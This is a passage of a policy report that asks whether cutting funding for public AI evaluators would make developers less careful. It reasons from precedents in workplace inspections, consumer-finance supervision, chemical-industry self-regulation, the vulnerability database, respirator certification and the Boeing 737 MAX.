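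Earlier research was mixed. Levine cites three studies from 1979 to 1991 that found no link between inspections and injuries, and several later ones that found inspections helped. The Californian result deserves more weight because none of those studies could use randomly assigned inspections. However, it covers only one state and one kind of inspection, at single-site firms with at least ten employees.

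Abolishing the inspectors could raise injuries by more than about a tenth. The comparison measures the effect of an actual visit but not the effect of the threat, as Levine acknowledged, because the firms that Cal/OSHA did not choose still knew that an inspector might come. If inspections ended altogether, firms that had been careful because they feared a visit might also relax.

The five-year improvement is also a little hard to explain by deterrence alone. Levine suggests that firms may improve because they correct a violation, get information from the inspector, or become more aware of safety through the visit. A firm that learns that a machine needs a guard can keep benefiting from the guard long after it stops worrying about the inspector.

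### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025

The cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices how American lenders treat their customers, should provide a modern test. The Trump administration took control of the bureau in February 2025. It ordered many employees not to work and tried to reduce the staff from 1,689 positions to 207, until courts intervened, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration's changes to the CFPB cost Americans $19B* (2026). Congress also cut the maximum the bureau can request by 46%, from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*.

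*Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) cites findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau had usually begun about 29 enforcement actions a year. Between April 2025 and October 2026 it began one, compared with about 45 at the old rate.

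In the deterrence model, lenders should have responded to a change this large. But as of early December 2026, no study seems to have measured whether they did. The official inquiries have mostly examined the bureau itself. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in February that the GAO's first review gave a timeline of the cuts and left their effects to a later report. According to the same journal, the inspector general responsible for the bureau found in August that stop-work orders had temporarily interrupted supervision and enforcement, but that the proposed dismissals had limited effects because the courts had paused them. The bureau's leaders would not give the inspector general's staff an interview, according to the Federal Reserve OIG (2026).

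The best-known estimate of the damage is $19 billion in one year, from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a strong defender of the bureau. According to the Associated Press, that total includes projected savings of about $10 billion from a cap on credit card late fees and $5 billion from a limit on overdraft fees. The other $4 billion is relief that customers might have received from lawsuits and settlements that the bureau dropped. A court had blocked the cap on late fees, and Congress had overturned the overdraft limit. Almost four-fifths of the total therefore comes from lost rules, and no part of it measures whether lenders treated customers worse because fewer examiners were watching.

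Customers' complaints come closer to showing how lenders behaved. Under the previous administration, about half of the complaints made through the bureau ended with some relief for the customer, and the Associated Press reports that the share has since dwindled. Lenders may have become less willing to settle once the bureau stopped pressing them. But the fall is hard to interpret, because the mix of complaints may have changed and the inspector general found that cancelled and expired contracts had temporarily disrupted the complaints database.

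By contrast, the bureau's new leadership argues that years of its rules, supervision and threatened enforcement raised the price of credit for lenders and borrowers (CFPB, 2026). That could be true even if lenders now treat their customers worse, since supervision can protect customers and also make credit more expensive.

The bureau supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets and other regulators examine smaller ones, so researchers may eventually be able to do a proper study by comparing banks above and below that threshold before and after 2025. For now, the bureau's cuts show how quickly a government can stop inspecting firms, but they add almost no evidence on how firms respond.

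### What deterrence predicts for AI developers

UK AISI and the US centre cannot fine a developer or take away its licence. If the penalty is zero, the expected penalty is zero as well, whether an evaluator catches 10% of faults or 2%:

10% × $0 = 2% × $0 = $0

The deterrence model therefore predicts that cutting an evaluator's budget will not affect developers. It also predicts that a fully funded evaluator will not affect them, which is wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed faults that public evaluators reported. They must have had some reason other than fear of a penalty. So the size of the effects in Dallas or in polluted counties is a poor guide to what AI developers would do, even though the evidence from Dallas is strong.

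The penalty may not be quite zero, since a developer could reasonably fear that a bad test result would lead to something like the export controls on Fable 5. But that kind of penalty is up to the White House, and cutting the US centre's budget would hardly change what the White House is willing to do.

Thrift supervision provides a better objection, because much of the supervisors' work was persuasion. The examiners who checked the books could not order a thrift to correct anything. Supervisors could ask its directors for changes, and officials in Washington preferred a negotiated agreement to a formal order even when a thrift was behaving recklessly. Many observers thought the system was weak, yet risky lending grew quickly when the supervisors left. On the surface, a supervisor who visits regularly and asks for changes resembles an AI evaluator who reports a weakness and asks the company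 to fix it.

If persuasion failed, regulators in Washington could order a thrift to stop a practice, remove its managers or have it closed, and the thrift's directors knew this when a supervisor called. Kandrac and Schlusche could not test what supervisors' polite requests would have achieved without that power, because it existed in every district throughout the period.

Part of the Dallas case applies to AI because it concerns the supervisor rather than the firms. The district lost its specialists within months and still had to borrow staff two years later. An AI evaluator also depends on rare skills, so it might not regain its ability to find faults until long after its funding returns.

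If the Californian inspectors reduced injuries partly by telling managers about hazards they had missed, AI evaluators, who can only inform firms, could do some of the same good, and would do less of it with fewer staff. But the Californian inspectors could also issue fines, and Levine and his colleagues did not separate the effect of informing firms from the effect of threatening them.

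## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments when government stops watching

AI developers' promises to test their models and hold back dangerous ones are mostly voluntary, so the closest precedents are other companies' promises to regulate themselves. Studies of American factories suggest that companies keep such promises better when inspectors watch them. Under one industry scheme, companies could grade their own progress. Its members cut pollution no faster than non-members, although they may have had fewer accidents.

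### Factories that promised to police themselves

The EPA can reduce or waive some of the penalties for companies that discover and report their own violations of environmental law, provided they commit to policing themselves from then on. Companies that accept these terms set up internal procedures to prevent further violations.

A company can easily sign such a promise and change nothing in the factory. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies followed through. They used data on hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and counted a facility as committed to self-regulation if it accepted the EPA's bargain.

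Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to police themselves when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that facilities that began policing themselves only after the EPA said it would punish them did not improve their compliance. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.

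Short's explanation is that a threat turns self-policing into a "cat-and-mouse game", while a voluntary promise depends partly on managers wanting to do the right thing. James Salzman, a law professor who once managed environmental affairs for the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, told the same magazine that internal audits need senior managers' support, which they are more likely to give freely than "at gunpoint".

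This is more encouraging for public evaluators than the deterrence model, in which monitoring a firm is useless without a penalty. An evaluator with no power to penalize companies might still help them keep their commitments by monitoring them. If so, a funding cut that reduced its monitoring would do harm.

However, nobody assigned the threats or inspections at random. The EPA presumably threatens companies it already distrusts, and some of those would have ignored their promises anyway. Short and Toffel took past records into account, but a regulator may know things about a company that its record does not show. The surveillance result is harder to explain this way, because inspectors tend to visit facilities they distrust and more visits uncover more violations. Both should have made the heavily watched facilities look worse. The result could still arise if inspectors concentrate on large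 plants, whose owners can afford better compliance departments.

The study is hard to apply to AI mainly because every facility in it was subject to a law with penalties. Even a factory that made its promise freely knew it could be penalized if an inspector found it breaking the Clean Air Act. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement", and their evidence doesn't show how well surveillance would work without any enforcement.

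### The chemical industry's promise

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with very little outside checking. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

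The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have procedures for reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to verify them. A board member of the trade association that ran the programme described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had expelled nobody for falling short by the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

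King and Lenox used the federal register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Members were dirtier than non-members at the start, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that removed fixed differences between facilities. They found no significant effect, but the test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore fairly confident that the programme had not helped its members pollute less, but cautious about saying that it had made them worse. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than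 non-members did, which would have made them look dirtier at first.

The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, members of the programme kept improving at their old pace, while non-members improved faster than before, possibly because campaigners and customers turned their attention to them. King and Lenox describe how such a programme can act as a "smoke screen", because good and bad companies look alike once they have signed the same promise.

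A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt better with the problem that companies choose whether to join. It examined 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for instance, may make Dow more likely to join, but it should not directly change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Members still did not reduce pollution relative to similar plants. In several versions of the analysis, the toxicity of their air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal improvement.

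### Fewer accidents, and certifiers who made little difference

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction from an implied baseline of about 4.3 (2.99 ÷ 0.693). When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% of the same baseline. Even the smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

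A likely reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies that already want to avoid accidents can benefit from shared advice without being forced to follow it. If AI developers behave similarly, they will probably protect their models from theft whether or not a government is watching, but will have less reason to keep an expensive safeguard that mainly protects other people.

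The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005, which should have made it harder for companies to fake compliance. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

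Certifiers may have had little left to improve. According to Quality Digest, 87% of the programme went beyond what American law required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because regulation had caught up. A company could also have passed without polluting less if certifiers mainly checked that it had the required procedures. Whatever the reason, these results suggest that outside checks do not always change what companies do.

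King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox cite, considered INPO highly successful and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox suggest from this contrast that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. Today's public AI evaluators are informed outsiders, but they cannot impose sanctions and have no regulator like the commission to back them.

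### What a press release can do

Publicity can partly make up for weak penalties. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when it fined a facility $40,000 or more.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this threshold as something close to a natural experiment. A facility fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. Johnson compared what later happened at facilities near those fined just above and just below $40,000, within the same industry. OSHA had not announced the policy, so companies had little reason to fight for a fine just below $40,000.

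A press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar facilities within 5 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. The effect weakened with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away, and injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

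The fines on either side of the threshold were almost the same, so the difference came from the publicity. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. In slides on the study, Johnson (2022) reports that the effect was much larger where unions were strong, and also larger where local newspapers were robust. Customers can react too. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the company's violations.

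In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) distinguishes publicity's effect on the company it names from its effect on companies that want to avoid being named. An AI evaluator that cannot publish can still influence the developer it tested, but other developers don't see the result and have less reason to fear a bad one of their own. The June 2026 halt to the US centre's publications therefore ended a very inexpensive way of influencing developers.

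The figure of 210 inspections would be far too high for AI, because it depends on how many other firms hear the news. Johnson's slides put the average improvement at facilities within 50 kilometres at 75% of what an inspection of each would have achieved. Together the two figures imply about 280 facilities per press release (210 ÷ 0.75). The US centre had agreements with five developers, so a damning report on one could influence four others. If each responded as strongly as the facilities near an OSHA case, the report would be worth three extra tests:

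4 developers × 0.75 = 3 tests.

That would still be a good result from publishing work the centre had already done. But AI developers might respond less than employers did to OSHA's press releases. Those releases told workers about dangers to themselves, and the workers could complain, organise or leave. Most of the people at risk from a cyber-attack or a biological weapon have no connection to the developer. Business customers are a more promising audience, since a company considering an AI agent would want to know that an attacker could take control of it.

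### Self-regulation as a way to keep the law away

Companies may also regulate themselves because they fear that the government will otherwise do it. Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) write that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to persuade companies to join voluntary programmes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study that examined the chemical association's confidential documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

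On this view, self-regulation is worth its cost to a company only while it makes an expensive law sufficiently less likely. If the law would cost the company $100 million and a voluntary safety programme costs $20 million, the programme must reduce the chance of the law by at least 20 percentage points to be worth its cost.

| Prospect of law | Chance of law without the programme | Chance of law with the programme | Expected saving |
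|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 10% | $30m |
| Weak | 10% | 5% | $5m |

The programme saves the company $10 million more than it costs when the prospect is strong, but loses $15 million when the prospect is weak. In the weak case, the company would do better to drop the programme or keep only its inexpensive parts. It would probably abandon expensive precautions that outsiders can't see before it withdrew a published safety policy.

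The table treats the industry as one company. In practice, each company benefits when its rivals' good behaviour prevents legislation, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which some firms in a voluntary scheme cut pollution anyway, because the scheme would lose its credibility without them. A scheme that depends on a critical number of firms could collapse suddenly if legislation became less likely and a few of them no longer found it worthwhile to take part.

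This motive depends on what legislators might do, not on an evaluator's budget, so developers could remain careful after a budget cut if a strict law still seemed likely. A cut would influence them mostly by signaling what the government intended to do next.

There is better evidence on why companies start these programmes than on what happens when the threat of regulation fades. None of the studies of Responsible Care isolates the effect of a weaker threat. They do show that the wish to avoid regulation can produce a programme that looks better than it performs, since members did not cut pollution faster even when the industry had strong reasons to impress legislators. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation,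 and also seem to need clear and impartial evaluation. Such evaluation makes it harder for companies to pretend they are acting.

The theory fits American AI policy only loosely. The June 2026 executive order ruled out compulsory licensing, but members of Congress were still drafting laws, so regulation had become less likely but was still possible. OpenAI also called for mandatory testing, which is odd for a company that volunteers to avoid a law, though it may have wanted one national law in place of many state ones.

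### How far the evidence carries over to AI

In theory, self-regulation should be easier in AI because there are only a handful of leading developers. Each has more to lose if the industry's promises fail, and none can go unnoticed among 1,500 others, as a chemical firm could. Nuclear power also had few companies, but King and Lenox point out that regulation had reduced competition between them. AI developers compete intensely, so one that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not.

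Short and Toffel found that factories kept their promises better when their competitors were under heavy surveillance too, perhaps because a company can more easily take precautions if its rivals face the same scrutiny. If that is the reason, weakening an evaluator could make it harder even for a conscientious developer to keep its commitments.

Measuring the effect in AI would be much harder. Chemical plants report their emissions in pounds, and OSHA counts violations of written rules. AI developers mostly write their own commitments and decide for themselves whether they have met them, much as the members of Responsible Care did. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries, because few had such detailed public data. A public evaluator's tests are among the few measurements of an AI model's risks that its developer does not control. If those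 tests became rarer, developers could become less careful without outsiders noticing, so the lack of a visible decline would be poor evidence that nothing had changed.

AI evaluators usually need the developer's permission, whereas inspectors enforcing the Clean Air Act did not need the factory's. A developer can therefore end the scrutiny when keeping its promise becomes expensive. But a developer that invites outsiders in without being threatened resembles the factories that committed freely, which were more likely to follow through. Factories with poor records were less likely to keep their promises even under inspectors they could not refuse, and an AI developer with a similar record could decline to be tested.

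## What happened when public technical services lost money or expertise

Public AI evaluators cannot punish companies, so they are more like the public databases and laboratories that companies use in ordinary business than like inspectors. Some of those services have also lost money or staff. Industry campaigned to save some of them and worked around the loss of others. The largest American aircraft manufacturer did much of the aviation regulator's work itself.

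### The vulnerability database

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme numbers reported software security flaws so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an American government agency, pays for the programme, and MITRE, a non-profit, runs it.

NIST, the parent body of the US centre, copies each entry into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Contract analysts then score the flaw's severity, classify the mistake that caused it, and list the affected products in a format that security software can read. A company can use that list to scan thousands of computers automatically for known flaws.

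NIST's analysis of security vulnerabilities almost stopped in February 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the work was reserved for small businesses, and NIST's contractor became ineligible after a larger company bought it in 2021. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but had no new contract until May 2024. Second, CISA did not renew its funding for 2024, after providing nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the database's funding.

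The loss of money mattered, but NIST could have replaced it. The division chief in charge of the database was unwilling to ask for more because of other priorities, and NIST's leaders did not transfer funds until more than a month after the work had stopped. The sum was well under 1% of NIST's budget. A similar choice could hurt the US centre even if Congress did not cut NIST's budget.

Expertise took longer to restore than funding. The new analysts were not fully trained until November 2024, nine months after the stoppage. NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

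By then the main problem was volume. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

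In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw it lists. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be using, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. It still lists the others, but labels them "lowest priority" and analyses them only if a user asks and it has the staff. It also shelved almost all of its old backlog.

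The inspector general expected more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. At its record 2025 pace, NIST could analyse only about two-fifths of 100,000 flaws in a year.

### What the database's users did

More than 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary in April 2024 to demand an investigation. The letter's organiser told the inspector general that neither NIST nor the department had replied.

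Some users also began analysing flaws themselves, and others bought the data from private companies. In *NVD Changes 2026* (2026), Black Duck, one of the sellers, used NIST's April 2026 announcement to advertise its product. The inspector general surveyed the people who had signed the protest letter, and 75% of respondents said they relied on the database less than before the backlog. These respondents were probably unhappier than most users, yet 80% of them said the database provided data they could not get elsewhere. It still had about 300,000 users a month in the spring of 2026.

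Another government agency, CISA, stepped in quickly and began publishing its own analysis of new flaws in May 2024. It duplicated much of NIST's work, partly because the two agencies did not coordinate, even though they used the same contractor. CISA covered most of the same tasks, but in December 2024 it stopped listing affected products, partly because that was the most time-consuming task. NIST is now the only government source of these lists, which automatic scanning depends on.

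The severity scores also became less independent. NIST used to score every flaw itself, but it no longer routinely does so if the submitter has already provided a score. The submitter may be the company that made the faulty software. NIST officials warned that such scores could be biased, but the inspector general replied that the officials had given no evidence of bias.

Bias would be hard to detect, though. The inspector general had three specialists assess a sample of 69 flaws, with two working separately on each, and their assessments matched completely on only 8. (NIST says its own analysts train for months and double-check their scores, so they may agree more often.) A company that consistently chose the milder of two defensible ratings would not stand out. AI developers similarly have room for judgement when they rate the dangers of their own models.

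It is unclear how much harm the backlog did. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using, and federal agencies have two weeks to fix them. The inspector general, who thought NIST should analyse these flaws within one weekday, checked 226 and found that NIST had been late on 34% of them. Such delays make it more likely that a dangerous flaw goes unrepaired, but the inspector general did not estimate how many attacks resulted.

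NIST accepted all the recommendations but called the draft report unfair. Its lawyers objected that the inspector general had overlooked some of NIST's legal duties and the surge in reported flaws that came with the rise of AI.

### The contract for the CVE list

The CVE list of flaws nearly lost its funding in April 2025. On 15 April, MITRE confirmed that federal money for running it would run out the next day. That night, CISA used an option in MITRE's contract to extend it by 11 months. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract at $57.8 million.

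Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that the extension followed a day of alarm across the industry. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes MITRE thanking companies and others for their "overwhelming support" over those 24 hours. The timing suggests the outcry helped, but the contract already included the option to extend, and CISA might have used it anyway.

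Three alternatives appeared in the same week. Government Technology reports that members of the CVE board launched a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to protect the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence". Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* describes the other two, a European Union database and a decentralised numbering system introduced by a Luxembourg security researcher and a Google engineer.

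None of the alternatives had to replace the CVE list, so the episode doesn't show how well they would have done it. They could also have created the confusion that a common list prevents, since the same flaw can end up with several numbers if several organisations number flaws separately. The alternatives may have been more useful as a warning that the rest of the world would make its own arrangements if the American government stopped paying.

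Funding for the CVE programme has since become more secure. Its board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO (2026). *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and that unnamed sources describe the programme as a protected line in CISA's budget. But even the board could not see the terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.

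A planned amendment to Congress's 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials had reservations about a firmer legal basis and warned that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt.

### The laboratory that certifies respirators

American employers whose workers need respirators must provide models certified by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Its laboratory in Pittsburgh tests N95 masks, firefighters' breathing equipment and similar devices. A certificate from a private laboratory would not satisfy the rule, so a manufacturer that cannot get NIOSH's approval loses most of the workplace market.

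On 1 April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services sent dismissal notices to about 90% of NIOSH's staff. According to CBS News, the department told them their duties were unnecessary or "virtually identical" to work done elsewhere in the agency, but nobody else could approve respirators. The approval laboratory stopped work with about 100 applications in progress.

Manufacturers lobbied to get the staff back. North American Mining's *NIOSH employees reinstated* (2025) reports that the International Safety Equipment Association (ISEA), which represents equipment makers, led a national campaign. The National Association of Manufacturers says it told the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., that certification was essential to American competitiveness (NAM).

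By mid-May, Kennedy had reinstated 328 employees. ASSP's *NIOSH reinstatements a critical step forward for worker safety* reports that he had also reversed layoffs at the respirator laboratory. *NIOSH Approval of Respirators Alive and Well (After a Close Call)* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the approval service was working in September. In January 2026 the department revoked all the remaining layoff notices. About 873 people could return, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*. Congress gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the year.

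Both manufacturers' associations described this as a success for their lobbying, but others had also pressed for it. Michigan Public (2025) credits the May reversal to a coal miner's lawsuit and pressure from members of Congress, including Republicans from West Virginia. About a third of the 328 worked in Morgantown, West Virginia, and another third ran a health programme for emergency workers and survivors of the September 11 attacks. This suggests that miners, first responders and their representatives had more influence than mask manufacturers. The manufacturers' case probably mattered more at the respirator laboratory, where the interruption directly stopped them from selling new products.

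The courts also limited the damage. After a legal challenge, many of the dismissed staff stayed on paid leave for months, so the department could call them back. If they had all left for other jobs in April 2025, the laboratory might have recovered as slowly as the vulnerability database did.

### The 737 MAX

An American airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, and in 2009 it began letting Boeing select and manage those employees.

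The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The inquiries found that the FAA had too little expertise of its own. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 authorised Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had not known enough about the MCAS software to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel thought that if the agency's engineers had fully understood the software, they would probably have asked for an extra analysis, which would probably have exposed the danger.

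Boeing was partly responsible for the FAA's lack of knowledge. The company made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. With more engineers, the FAA would have asked more questions, but Boeing could still have given false answers.

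Delegation was a policy choice that Congress had encouraged, and it would have existed even with a larger FAA. A 2012 law directed the agency to look for ways to streamline certification. Another law, signed weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, pushed it to delegate more, but came too late to affect the plane's certification. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the certification system sound and supported keeping delegation. But the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the crashes on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, as well as Boeing's errors and secrecy.

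The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. More money or expertise would not have solved that problem, because the engineers had already identified the risks.

These failures made one another worse. Under delegation, Boeing did most of the detailed checking of MCAS. The FAA could still have caught the mistake if it had had enough specialists to follow the design as it changed, and if Boeing had told them about the changes. The FAA's shortage of specialists was therefore an important cause of the failure, but probably not sufficient on its own. The case is poor evidence about budget cuts in particular, because the FAA had not suddenly lost money or staff as NIST and NIOSH did.

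Other countries also became less willing to rely on FAA certification. They had generally accepted the FAA's judgement, but after the second crash many grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020.

AI testing has a similar weakness. For example, after OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards, UK AISI could not verify the final version. The FAA, however, could have insisted on seeing the later design or refused the certificate.

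### When industry defends a public service

Companies have more reason to defend a service if they need its certificate to sell their products, use it as a common reference, or have customers who ask for it. The table compares the four services with the US centre.

| Service | Needed to sell? | Common reference? | Do customers rely on it? | Industry's response to weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability database | No | Yes | Yes | Protest, then private substitutes |
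| CVE list | No | Yes | Yes | Alarm within a day, and planned alternatives |
| Respirator certification | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law | Lobbying to restore it |
| Aircraft certification | Yes | Yes, including abroad | Yes | Boeing did much of the work itself |
| US centre's AI testing | Not formally | Only weakly | Perhaps some | OpenAI asked Congress for more money |

Respirator makers acted so quickly because they needed certificates, but that need doesn't guarantee that industry will want rigorous public testing. A company that needs a certificate mostly wants to get it without delay. Respirator makers could only get theirs from NIOSH, so they needed its laboratory to have staff. Boeing could do the FAA's checks itself, so a thinly staffed regulator was much less of an obstacle to its programme.

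The CVE list has no legal power over software companies, but it was hard to replace because a common reference is valuable when everyone uses the same one. The database's severity scores were easier to replace, since another agency or a private firm could produce its own. The database was also harder to defend because its benefit was spread among hundreds of thousands of users. Each user lost a little, and most could buy a substitute or put up with worse data.

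Developers can release a model without the US centre's approval, so they lack the strongest reason for industry to support AI testing. OpenAI came close to needing that approval during the limited release of GPT-5.6. If the White House routinely asked developers to limit releases while the centre tested their models, a short-staffed centre would delay sales, and developers would have much the same motive as the respirator makers to support it. The voluntary 30-day review in the June 2026 executive order may already create a weak version of that motive.

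The centre hardly provides a common reference either, because it stopped publishing its assessments in June. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that the centre's published research helps model developers and the people who design tests for models. UK AISI's free testing software is closer to a shared tool, but it is already public, so developers could keep using it if the institute lost its funding.

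Customer demand is harder to judge. Anthropic quoted the centre's praise when it brought back Fable 5, presumably because it thought customers would care. But customers who are reassured by one favourable sentence may not be asking for a thorough test. Businesses also have no legal duty to choose a model that the government has tested, whereas employers are legally required to buy certified respirators.

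### OpenAI's call for more money

On 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI nevertheless announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would ask Congress to increase funding for AI testing at the Commerce Department. Rozen reports that OpenAI wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Altman would also argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

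OpenAI had just called for mandatory testing, so it apparently accepts government-required tests, provided the results cannot block a release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes this as a request for the capacity to evaluate models without the authority to stop them.

The request could be both sincere and self-interested. Public testers had found faults in OpenAI's products that the company wanted to fix, and taxpayers would pay for more of that testing. Capable testers might also protect developers from crude decisions by officials who understand the models less well. And a well-funded centre gives Congress an alternative to licensing, which would cost OpenAI far more than its lobbying does.

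OpenAI's support is therefore good evidence that a leading developer values public testing, but weaker evidence that it would defend a tester that obstructed it. OpenAI opposed compulsory approval by the centre, which would give the industry its strongest reason to protect the centre's budget. Its opposition is reasonable for a company worried about delays, since an office of perhaps 30 people could become a serious bottleneck. But without compulsory approval, a developer that disliked the centre's findings could stop supporting it and lose little.

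IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its assigned work on preparing the country for advanced AI, more than five times its 2026 budget of $15 million. OpenAI's call for more funding had not produced an increase by early December. The respirator makers had won back their laboratory's staff within weeks, but they were asking the government to restore an established service, with workers' groups, members of Congress and a lawsuit on their side. OpenAI was asking for a large expansion of a young service, and its customers could buy its models whether or not Congress agreed.

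## Who does the testing when government steps back

Private organisations already test advanced AI models, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of these testers work inside their companies. Some testing would therefore continue if governments stopped. But most substitutes for government evaluators also need the developer's permission, and few have access to what intelligence agencies know about the people who might misuse a model.

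The table compares the main candidates by who pays, who controls access, whether the tester can see classified information about threats, and whether it can publish findings the developer would rather keep private.

| Tester | Who pays | Who controls access | Classified information | Publishing against the developer's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators on ordinary contracts | Donors or the developer | Developer | Not normally | Often only with consent |
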